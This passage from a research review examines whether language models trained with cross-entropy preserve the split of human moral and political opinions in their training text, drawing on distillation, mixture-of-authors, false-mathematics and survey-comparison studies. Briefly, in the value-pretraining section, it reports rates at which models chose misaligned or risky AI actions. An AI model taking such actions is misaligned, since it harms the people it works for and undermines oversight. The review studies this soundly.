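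They tested four families of models, mostly base models, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, for up to 1,024 tokens. Its log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. Its entropy on its own continuations started close to the same value but kept rising.

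Larger models were hardly better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between entropy and log loss. For the two prose datasets the exponent was around −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11% smaller. For code it was around −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halves the gap. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, did somewhat better on prose, at about −0.13. Cao and colleagues suspect that a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text explains the improvement. These models are all well behind today's strongest, so the trend may have changed.

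Their explanation for the difference between prose and code is that prose contains more rare things. Imagine a model that goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens, m, as

m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because more data keeps bringing in new rare items. The formula predicts an exponent of −0.10 for the stories, at which reducing the gap to a tenth of its size would take ten billion times as much data.

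Cao and colleagues didn't examine moral content, but the pattern suggests that a one-word verdict at the start of an answer should be little affected, while a thousand-token essay could drift from its initial view at many more points.

The usual remedies (truncation, a lower temperature and instruction tuning) reduce entropy but increase log loss, which means that the model covers human text less well. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Their procedure estimates how much entropy would follow each candidate token, and lowers the probability of tokens that lead to unusually disordered text:

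new probability ∝ exp[(1 + a) ln q − a × future entropy]

Here q is the token's old probability, and the procedure fits the weight a separately at each position. This rule can favor an uncommon verdict followed by an orderly argument over an equally uncommon stray word. If the estimates of future entropy are accurate, the model becomes calibrated and its log loss is no higher than before. The guarantee covers only average log loss, so it doesn't protect every rare stance. The procedure is also impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

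### Small models that copy large ones

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to match the probabilities of a large "teacher". Unlike in pretraining, both sets of probabilities are available, so researchers can train with either direction of KL divergence and see what a limited model loses.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a model with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The paper recommends forward KL, although cross-entropy is a measure that naturally favors it.

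Wu and colleagues found only small differences between forward and reverse KL when they scored student models on following instructions. They attribute the differences to short training, since both directions have the same minimum. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) reply that a small student may never reach that minimum, and that a large vocabulary makes it harder to approach. In their simulations, the two directions produced similar final results with 1,000 possible outputs, but reverse KL got close to the target much sooner with 50,000.

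The two groups' measurements also disagree. Both groups distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into the smallest GPT-2 on the same 14,000 examples, and both scored the students by their overlap with reference answers. On the benchmark Unnatural Instructions, their scores for forward KL are close, at 19.3 and 19.0, but for reverse KL, Wu and colleagues report 19.4 and Luong and colleagues report 23.9. Some detail of the training presumably explains this gap, which makes any claim about which direction of KL gives better answers seem unreliable.

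The evidence about variety is more consistent. Luong and colleagues found that reverse KL made students overconfident. These students had an average confidence of 0.91, higher than the teacher's, compared with 0.75 for students trained with forward KL. They also repeated the same word pairs more often. When Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it for every teacher they tried. The direction of KL mattered two to three times as much as whether the training text came from the student or the teacher.

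The slopes of the two losses show why a minority view is vulnerable under reverse KL. For each token's logit they are

forward: q − p

reverse: q × (ln(q/p) − KL(q‖p))

Suppose the teacher gives "permissible" 40% but the student's probability for it has fallen to 0.1%. The forward slope is −0.399, which pushes the probability strongly back up. The reverse slope is −0.0065, about sixty times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's own tiny probability. A student trained with reverse KL could eventually recover a view that training has nearly eliminated, but only slowly.

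*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min et al., 2026) reports this kind of loss in mathematical reasoning. The teacher's entropy was 1.0 or more at 18.5% of the tokens in its answers, meaning that several continuations were plausible. The figure was 6.8% for a student trained with reverse KL on its own outputs. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeded 0.8 brought the student much closer to the teacher. A student trained with a general bonus for high entropy had about as much entropy overall, but matched the teacher less well at the uncertain tokens.

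That threshold would be too high for a two-sided moral question. Even a 50/50 split between two one-token verdicts has an entropy of only 0.693 nats, so the method would apply reverse KL alone at the word where writers disagree. Jin and colleagues designed the method for mathematics, and none of these distillation experiments tested moral questions. They do show that a small model can lose much of the variety preserved by the large model it copies.

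### Telling a poor fit from a compromise

A moral compromise is a position stated and maintained throughout a text, such as "wrong, but forgivable between friends". Most of the blurring in a limited model isn't compromise in this sense. A 50/50 prediction on two questions that the model fails to distinguish is a poor fit, even though it looks open-minded. The same is true of a series of verdicts borrowed from opposing authors, and of an essay that condemns a lie at the start and approves of it by the end without giving a reason.

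Improving the model should help show whether a mixed verdict comes from the authors or from the model's limits. If 5% of authors write that the lie is wrong but forgivable and a small model gives that answer 1% of the time, a better fit will raise the rate towards 5%. If no author wrote a text that mixes the two camps' verdicts, a better fit should make such texts rarer.

A compromise is hard to classify when the model has carried it over from another subject. Perhaps nobody in the corpus took a middle position on lying to a friend, but many people did on breaking a promise, and the model produces a similar argument about lying. This is leakage relative to the texts about lying, but it is still a real compromise. It may also improve the model's predictions, because the next person to write about lying to a friend might argue the same way.

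## Experiments that train models on contradictory text

The best prediction for an unsigned text depends on who probably wrote it. If authors fall into a few types, the probability of a continuation is

p(text | context) = Σ p(text | author) × p(author | context)

where the sum runs over the types. The first factor is how often that type of author would continue in this way. The second is how probable that type is, given the text so far. When the context contains no clue to the author, the second factor is simply each type's share of the corpus, which gives the 60/40 mixture for the question about lying to a friend.

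### Working out who is writing

Suppose 60% of authors condemn such lies and 40% permit them, and that 30% of the first group's texts and 5% of the second's begin with the phrase "as a matter of principle". Then 18% of all texts (0.6 × 0.3) are by the first group and begin with the phrase, and 2% (0.4 × 0.05) are by the second group and do so. The first group therefore wrote nine tenths of the texts that begin with the phrase, so when a text begins this way, Bayes' rule moves the weights from 60/40 to 90/10.

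After this opening, a model that matches its corpus should answer "wrong" 90% of the time. Researchers would accurately measure a 90/10 split if their prompt happened to include the phrase, and a 60/40 split if it didn't.

The model's own words join the context and change the weights too. Suppose a second phrase has the same two frequencies, and the phrases occur independently within each group. At 90/10, the model produces the second phrase with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 27.5%. If it does, the weights move to about 98/2. If it doesn't, they move to about 87/13. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 90/10. With plain sampling, a text can therefore shift toward one group as it gets longer, without changing how often each group comes up over many texts.

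This does more harm with facts. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a model that samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then continues as though its own sentence were evidence about the menu. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper picks the name Maxwell at random, and its context then lists Maxwell as the author. A sampled verdict on lying can't be mistaken in quite this way, because there was no particular author to identify. But the argument that follows it may sound far more certain than a 60/40 split warrants.

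Cross-entropy training encourages a network to learn this kind of updating. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies texts that make two claims, either both true or both random. As with the two questions about lying, a network has a lower loss if it uses the first claim to predict the second.

The networks learned to separate true texts from false ones late in training. In one setting, where 99% of the texts were true, a network memorised the true claims within about 1,000 batches but started separating the texts only after about 7,500. In between, when a text's first claim was false, the network still predicted with near certainty that the second would be true. A briefly trained model might likewise learn what people say about lying before it learns which opinions go together.

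Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta trained on ordinary text. They had it complete statements about which language a person speaks. Putting two false statements before the one to be completed, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the author weights inside the network. They trained small transformers on sequences of rolls, each from one of three biased dice, without labelling which die. The network's hidden state was close to a weighted average of three fixed vectors, one for each die, and the weights closely followed the exact Bayesian probabilities as the rolls accumulated. When the researchers substituted their own weights, the output moved towards the corresponding mixture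 of the three dice, and its KL divergence from that mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

The averaging inside these networks is therefore the averaging of sources that the mixture formula requires. Yan and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They gave it statements by one of three invented personas, and the weight on the right persona rose from a third, with no statements, to 0.95 after 128. In this experiment they had no exact probabilities for comparison. The scheme failed in a small network trained on sequences with long-range bracket matching, so real text may contain structure that a few weights can't summarise.

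### Andreas's encyclopedia

Andreas ran the simplest test of whether a network keeps conflicting authors' beliefs separate. His artificial encyclopedia had three types of author. Two held different sets of beliefs, and the third held both sets. Each document listed ten statements its author believed, without naming the author's type. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time.

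The documents the model generated were split almost equally among the three types, as in the corpus, with slightly more of the third type. That small excess might be chance, or it might arise because a single stray statement is enough to move a document from either of the first two types into the third.

Andreas tested whether the network represented the author's type by training a linear classifier on its hidden state at the fifth token of each document. The classifier identified the type correctly in 98% of documents it hadn't seen. He then steered the network by setting its starting state to the average state for documents of the first type. It generated text of that type 89% of the time, and the rest fitted the third type. Training had therefore preserved the first type's beliefs well enough for Andreas to elicit them separately.

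Equal shares are a weak test of whether a network learns proportions, because a network that moved every split closer to equal would have done just as well on this encyclopedia as one that matched the actual split among its authors.

Andreas also describes an earlier experiment on real disagreements, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One number in the network's state indicated whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. Fixing that number at a high or low value made the network generate praise or complaints. The network could therefore still produce either opinion after training on reviews that contradicted each other.

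Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested what a network predicts when an author from its training data answers a new question. They gave each arithmetic operator a true and a false meaning, so the same symbol could mean addition or subtraction, and labelled each equation with the agent that wrote it. In one corpus, some agents mostly used the true meanings for every operator and others mostly used the false ones. The network then extended an agent's habit to an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another corpus, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, and the network's predictions showed no clear pattern for an operator new to that agent.

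Joshi and colleagues used classifiers to read both the true and false answers from the network's state before it produced either, whichever agent the equation belonged to. The classifiers recovered these answers 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 24% to 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. It seems that the network computed both answers and the agent's label determined which one it produced. This was an easy case because real authors are not labeled and the researchers made the two answers equally hard to compute.

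If moral views work similarly, a model could extend an author's outlook to a new question only where the corpus shows which verdicts tend to go together.

### When one answer is correct

The statements in Andreas's experiment were arbitrary, so no author's beliefs were easier to learn than another's. In real text, one side of a disagreement may have some advantage other than appearing more often. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for such an advantage by training models on both correct and incorrect mathematics.

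The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version, the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In the other, all errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of probability:

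share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

The sum covers every incorrect solution the error-generating program could have written for that problem. Half the solutions in the corpus were correct, so a network that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors took.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
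|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Small networks have low figures for random errors because a network that is bad at algebra spreads probability over all the possible errors, which averaged 12 per problem. The figures don't show a bias toward wrong answers. Krestnikov checked this by training networks on a related corpus with no errors. The smallest gave correct solutions a share of only 64.1%, while the one with 86 million parameters gave them 99.7%.

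At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had an advantage of nine points over random errors. A second corpus, in which each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave nearly the same figure, 59.4%. Both results depart from frequency matching. The model's failure to memorise which error went with which problem wouldn't explain this, because the measure adds up all the errors.

Against a single false rule, the advantage disappeared. The shares fell a little below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were shorter, by 0.58 tokens (single characters) on average. A text's probability has one factor for each token, so an imperfect network loses a little more probability on a longer solution. An earlier draft attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, but Krestnikov withdrew that explanation after comparing solutions of equal length.

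Larger networks behaved similarly on problems they hadn't seen in training. From 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a false rule. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia text and consistently replaced names in half of the training paragraphs, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The networks rated the original paragraph above the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

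The results for unequal splits are less complete. The smallest network rated the false answer higher on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did, so frequency clearly mattered. But a network that matched a 40/60 split exactly would rate the false answer higher every time. These figures count only how often that happened, and don't measure how close the probabilities were to 40/60.

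For random errors, Krestnikov did measure the probabilities. With one, two and four incorrect solutions for each correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave correct solutions 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1% of the probability. Their shares of the corpus were 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The probability fell as correct solutions became rarer, but stayed well above their frequency in the corpus.

### Two withdrawn experiments and a control

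Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with one incorrect answer. Suppose half of all texts give the correct answer and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong ones. The correct answer is then ten times as common as any single wrong one (50% versus 5%), though correct texts are no more common than incorrect texts overall. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 77.6% when it was compared with only the error in the corpus, instead of 59.0%.

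This undermined two of Krestnikov's own experiments. He had suspected that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description. In the first experiment, he gave each type of problem between one and ten false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The correct solution beat a single incorrect one 47% of the time with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But its share against all the incorrect solutions was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

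The second experiment used a single false rule, which added an offset to the product of two numbers. The offset came from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, so a larger table made the rule more complicated. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, but its share against every error the table could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov no longer presents either experiment as evidence that networks filter out a false system because it is complicated.

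A consistent false rule doesn't always keep an equal share against correct solutions. In the simplest setting, the false rule was a table with one entry, which is perfectly consistent, yet correct solutions held a 55.6% share, and 62.6% in the smallest network. Krestnikov points out that this rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but has not tested an explanation.

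Another experiment tested whether it matters that a network can predict which error will appear. The scoring used the same set of about 17.5 incorrect answers per problem throughout, and only the method of choosing the error for the corpus changed. Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave these results, though Krestnikov tried the third method only on the two smallest:

| How the corpus chose its incorrect answer | Share of the correct answer |
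|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, by a formula no network learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the errors were unpredictable. At 474 million parameters, it held 43.4% of the total, and 65.1% when compared only with the incorrect answer actually chosen. The chosen error therefore had only about 23%, and the remaining third was scattered over errors that the corpus would not have used for that problem. These figures don't quite support reading the bottom row as a preference for a false system that the network can learn. The network may have been less sure of its arithmetic, but Krestnikov says the saved data can't settle this.

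Splitting one side's answers among many wordings also affects moral verdicts. If 40% of authors write "wrong" and the other 60% split evenly between "fine", "harmless", "permissible" and "kind", the most common answer is "wrong", although most authors disagree with it. Krestnikov's networks may show the same effect when they always take the most probable token. With this method, the 86-million-parameter networks trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, against 35.5% for those trained with a false rule. Part of that gap could arise because the random errors are split among many forms.

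### From false rules to moral outlooks

Krestnikov's networks were not trained on moral arguments, so applying these results to morality is an inference. The argument for it is that a moral outlook works much like a rule. Someone who thinks all lying is wrong will condemn a white lie, a lie on a loan application and a lie to a dying relative. Someone who judges lies by the harm they do will reach different verdicts that are about as predictable, so neither set looks like random error. If consistently false algebra can receive half the probability alongside correct algebra, a moral outlook should be able to keep its share alongside a rival that nobody can prove correct.

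The inference is weaker for people whose moral verdicts follow no pattern a model could learn. Their texts are closer to the random errors, which lost about nine points to the correct solutions at 86 million parameters. A model might therefore under-represent a loose collection of individual judgements relative to a tidy doctrine, even if equally many authors supported each. Even tidy systems sometimes lose ground, as the false rule with a single offset did.

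Style could also affect which view a model favors. Krestnikov kept the format of correct and incorrect solutions the same, but people with different moral views often write differently. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained language models on invented biographies that contradicted each other and varied in style. According to Krestnikov's summary, the models followed the more formal and polished version. A model might therefore favor a moral view popular among academics over one that people mostly express in forum comments.

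Mathematical answers can also be checked. When a model gives correct solutions a 59% share, nine points more than they had in the corpus, anyone can verify that the shift favoured the truth. If a model favoured one moral outlook by the same margin, researchers could see that it had departed from the corpus, but they would have no agreed way to tell whether it had moved towards the right answer.

Other mathematics also supports correct mathematics. Krestnikov built checks from other kinds of problem into the false-rule solutions, and networks then rated the correct version higher in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. He didn't measure shares here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It isn't obvious what would provide such checks in ethics. A moral outlook might conflict with its holders' judgments on other questions, but people have defended incompatible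 outlooks for centuries without either side running into a contradiction as plain as an arithmetic error.

Krestnikov's measure can't detect a compromise, which is its biggest limitation for the question of averaging. It compares the correct solution with a fixed list of incorrect ones and ignores everything else the network might write. If a network gave 30% to the correct answer, 30% to the false one and 40% to some number in between, the correct share would still be 50%. His results therefore show whether one side displaces the other but provide little evidence about whether the two blend. Moral questions also have far more defensible middle positions than these problems do.

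### Training on a chosen set of values

Nobody appears to have trained a language model on moral texts with a known split of stances and then measured the split it reproduces. A researcher could do this with few resources by generating texts from two outlooks in a 70 to 30 ratio, training a model on them without author labels, and counting its verdicts on new questions, including any compromises. The closest existing experiments add one set of values to an ordinary corpus.

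In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of principles, which they call a constitution, and had a model write short comments on documents from the standpoint of someone who holds those principles. They inserted comments, each preceded by a special marker, into about 10% of the documents, including all those that a classifier had rated harmful. They then trained another model on the documents and comments with ordinary cross-entropy, and post-trained it on conversations in which the assistant speaks in the same voice. The comments made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

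The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those trained with the comments throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest when they had to choose between values. Those trained without the comments, or with them only at the end of pretraining, ranked learning and creativity highest. On dilemmas about the conduct of AI systems, including the comments throughout pretraining reduced the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. For smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the reduction was only about 2 points.

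The mixture formula suggests how so little text could have such an effect. The comments are rare in the corpus as a whole, but they are the only kind of text that follows the marker in training. The marker works like the phrase "as a matter of principle" in the earlier example, except that it is nearly conclusive evidence of what kind of text comes next. Some of the smaller experiments fit this reading. When Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person, so that they no longer presented a speaker's own values, the model followed the constitution about as poorly as one trained without comments.

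The values also had to persist through post-training. The reduction in risky choices depended on conversations that matched the voice of the comments. To see what came from pretraining alone, the researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular principle. The model that had seen the comments still cited the missing principles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model that hadn't seen the comments never cited them.

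This is good evidence that a distinctive outlook can persist in a model alongside a lot of text that doesn't share it. It is much weaker evidence about how often the model expresses each outlook, because Minder and colleagues tested assistants that had already been post-trained in the desired voice and didn't measure how often the base models expressed the new values without the marker.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the training text showed AI systems behaving well or badly. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action, the one people would not want an AI to take, on 45% of the test questions. Removing text about AI before training lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%.

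The added documents amounted to only 1% as much text as the original corpus. But most of a web corpus has nothing to do with how an AI should act, so they may have been a large part of the text on that subject. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show that they had disproportionate influence. The change was in the direction expected from cross-entropy training. Checking whether its size was also as expected would require a count of the relevant documents on each side, which these figures don't provide.

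## Comparing base models with surveys and with their training text

To test whether full-sized base models keep the spread of human opinion, most studies compare them with surveys, which show how many people hold each view. A few studies have instead sampled the training corpus and estimated how many documents take each side. Cross-entropy training should make a base model match the documents, so the model will match the public only as far as the documents do.

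### Sampled answers and the American public

Grief-Albert and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a survey. They took 59 questions, each with four answer options, from a 2019 survey on economic inequality by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They tested three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, alongside the post-trained versions of those models.

The base models continued an unfinished interview and never saw the answer options. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, and another language model, the judge, matched each answer to one of the four options or rejected it as unusable. Between 79% and 87% of the base models' answers were usable. A human annotator checked 200 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 74% of them, so the sorting adds some error.

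The researchers also tested six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. To specify a group, they added an earlier exchange in which the participant says, for example, "I am a Democrat." They instead instructed the post-trained models to play a survey participant. When no group was specified, the instruction asked for "the full range of American opinion".

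The table gives the average errors over the whole public and the six groups. Total variation distance is the smallest share of a model's answers that would have to change for its distribution to match people's. For example, a 50/50 split is 0.10 away from a 60/40 split. Wasserstein distance also counts how many options over each answer would have to move. The last column shows the results of asking each model to state the percentages outright.

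| Model | Sampled answers, total variation | Sampled answers, Wasserstein | Stated percentages, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 |
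| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 |
| Uniform guess (25% for each option) | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 |

On both measures, the base models' sampled answers were closer than the post-trained models' to those of the public and of every group. The post-trained models also repeated themselves more. The word-pair overlap between two answers to the same question was 8 to 14 times as high for them as for the base models, even though the researchers had flattened the post-trained models' probabilities to encourage variety. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), from a much larger collaboration, reached a similar conclusion about human behaviour more broadly.

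A base model can be closer to the survey than a post-trained model and still match it poorly. Measured by total variation distance, the base models were closer to the survey than a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They were closer in every comparison for Democrats and the very liberal, and in none for Republicans or the very conservative. Much of this difference arises because Democrats agreed with each other more on these questions, so a uniform guess matches them less well (a distance of 0.325, against 0.250 for Republicans). But each base model's distance from the survey was also 0.03 to 0.04 higher for Republicans than for Democrats.

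The base models beat the uniform guess on Wasserstein distance in 20 of 21 comparisons. Suppose people's answers to a question split 10/50/30/10 over the four options and a model's split 10/20/60/10. The model and the uniform guess both have a total variation distance of 0.30 from people's answers, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.30 for the model and 0.40 for the uniform guess, because the model's misplaced answers are all one option away from where they should be. The base models seem to make many errors of this kind.

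Sampling error explains only a small part of the base models' total variation distance from the public. With about 80 usable answers per question, even a perfect model would appear about 0.07 away. So these models produced a broad range of opinions, but in noticeably wrong proportions. This fits the loss function, which penalises a model much more for dropping a common view than for misjudging its share. The average distances don't show whether the models chose the middle options too often, as they would if they blended opposing views.

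### Why differences between groups shrink

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups were, comparing each of the 15 pairs of groups in the survey with the same pair in each model's answers. The base models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as the survey, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but the differences were only 66% to 70% as large as they are among people. The post-trained models matched the survey's order less closely (0.35 to 0.59) and roughly doubled the differences.

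The 70% could come from partial averaging. Suppose a model's answers for each group are a mixture of that group's real answers and the general public's:

model(group) = (1 − w) × group + w × public

Subtracting one group's distribution from another's cancels the public's part and leaves 1 − w times the true difference. A w of 0.3 would produce the 70%. This would still be an average of probabilities, so individual answers could remain one-sided.

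Weak conditioning would lead to the same formula. One line is limited evidence about a speaker, and people sometimes write "I am a Democrat" just before they disagree with the party. If such texts are common in the corpus, a model that matched its corpus should give some probability to answers that few Democrats in a survey would choose. If weak conditioning is the cause, more evidence about the speaker should bring the differences between groups closer to their size among people, but it won't help as much if the network can't separate the groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues used only one-line descriptions, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

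Ordinary sampling noise has the opposite effect. Even if a model treated two groups identically, two samples of 80 answers would differ by about 0.10 on average. The true figure could therefore be somewhat below 70%, assuming the researchers averaged the distances question by question, as they did for their main error measure.

A different kind of noise could also shrink the differences. If some of a model's answers are close to random whatever the context, they enter the formula in the same way as the general public's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports some evidence for this. The researchers gave models a target, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one outcome at a time, 200 times. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters missed their targets by 0.19 to 0.20 on average, and their post-trained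 versions missed by 0.34 to 0.54.

The base models did particularly badly with five options. They missed one uneven target by 0.30 to 0.36, while a uniform guess would have missed it by 0.30. But a base model's training text rarely includes someone asking for a random draw and then getting one, so failure at this task is only indirect evidence about how well the model reproduces opinions learned from that text.

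Weak conditioning seems the most natural explanation, given how little the prompt said about the speaker, but this is a guess.

### Counting texts and counting people

A base model could reproduce its corpus perfectly and still do badly on a survey. A survey tries to count each person once. Cross-entropy counts each text, or more exactly each token, and some people write much more than others. If a share sᵢ of people hold view i and each of them contributes nᵢ texts of similar length, then the view's share of the texts is

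sᵢnᵢ / Σ sⱼnⱼ

Suppose 60% of people think it wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings and 40% think it permissible, but the second group writes three times as many texts per person. The corpus then has 60 texts that call the lie wrong for every 120 that permit it, a 33/67 split. A model that matches this corpus exactly has a total variation distance of 0.27 from the public. The base models' average error in the Pew comparison is about as large, so that error doesn't by itself show that training failed to preserve the split in the corpus.

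If a website reprints an essay a hundred times and the developers don't remove the duplicates, the essay counts a hundred times in training, although it has one author. People who write nothing aren't counted. Developers also change how much each text counts when they filter the text or train on some of it more than once.

Another difficulty is that Pew asked its questions in September 2019, while the models' corpora extend to 2024 or 2025. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that a model might reproduce the opinions of one period or a mixture of several.

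A model's answers may also fail to match public opinion even when the context offers a strong clue about who is speaking, such as the language of the question. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the wording changed. Although surveys find considerable differences between European publics, these models expressed nearly the same political opinions in every language. When the researchers trained two of the models towards the left or right using only English text, the models' answers shifted in all five languages.

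A model that represented each country's authors separately should have varied more. But all 15 models had been post-trained, so the result doesn't show whether their base versions would have varied.

### Comparing answers with the corpus

The better test of cross-entropy is whether a model's answers follow its training text. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects including abortion, the death penalty and voting rights. An earlier survey had asked 1,500 to 2,158 Americans whether they agreed with each ruling.

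To estimate the stance of a corpus, the researchers searched it for keywords from each case. They then had a language model rate how strongly each matching document supported the ruling, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and averaged the ratings. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's. The researchers also collected 30 answers per case from each of eight post-trained models, using several wordings and both orders of the options.

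Views in the training corpus sometimes differed sharply from public opinion. In the survey, 79% of respondents agreed with the ruling that allowed execution by lethal injection, but the documents about it in Dolma, a large public training corpus, had an average rating of 2.25, where 3 is neutral and lower ratings mean opposition. For two rulings on abortion, both the documents and the public leaned toward support, with ratings of 3.53 and 3.60 and agreement from 55% and 57% of respondents.

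The clearest results are for OLMo, an open model trained on the Dolma corpus. Across the 32 cases, the answers of two post-trained versions had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the stance of the corpus. The eight models' answers mostly had no significant correlation with public opinion. With only 32 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so Xu and colleagues could easily have missed a weak one. For both OLMo versions, however, the answers correlated significantly more strongly with the corpus than with the surveyed groups.

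*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* extended the comparison to base models. It used eight policy issues, such as migration, social welfare and law and order. A language model labelled sampled documents as supporting or opposing a policy, and the score for each issue was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The models responded to 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, and the researchers sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 per statement.

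The correlation between the model's answers and its main training corpus was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3 7B and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For the older Pythia it was 0.66, which was not significant because so many of its answers were unusable. Because the correlations are based on only eight issues, the 95% interval for Olmo is wide, from 0.62 to 0.99. Later stages of training raised Olmo's correlation only slightly, to between 0.93 and 0.96, so the agreement with the data was mostly in place before post-training, although the base models' stances were weaker and less consistent.

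These correlations are good evidence that models lean the same way as web text. They are weaker evidence that a particular model learned its stance from a particular corpus, because the pretraining corpora have similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them in the study of eight issues. In the court cases, GPT-4o's answers also followed the stance of Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained that model on.

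Correlation is also a poor test of whether a model has preserved the split of views in its corpus. Suppose that on four questions a corpus supports one side in 60%, 70%, 30% and 20% of its texts. A model that always gives the majority answer would support that side 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of the time, yet its correlation with the corpus would be 0.97. A model that moved every split most of the way to 50%, giving 52%, 54%, 46% and 44%, would have a correlation of 1. Total variation distance would detect both errors, but neither study reports it for models against their corpora.

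Xu and colleagues averaged the documents' ratings, which hides disagreement within the training text. A corpus in which half the documents strongly support a ruling and half strongly oppose it averages 3, as does one in which every document is neutral. The separate counts of supporting and opposing documents for the eight policy issues avoid this problem, but they leave neutral documents out of the score.

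The most suggestive evidence on averaging comes from law and order. The training documents were almost evenly divided on this issue, and most of the models had hardly any consistent stance on it. If the models drifted to the majority view, they should have amplified small leanings in the data. But a score near zero could also come from answers that flip with the wording of the question, so this is only a hint that they don't drift that way.

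### Comparing whole texts

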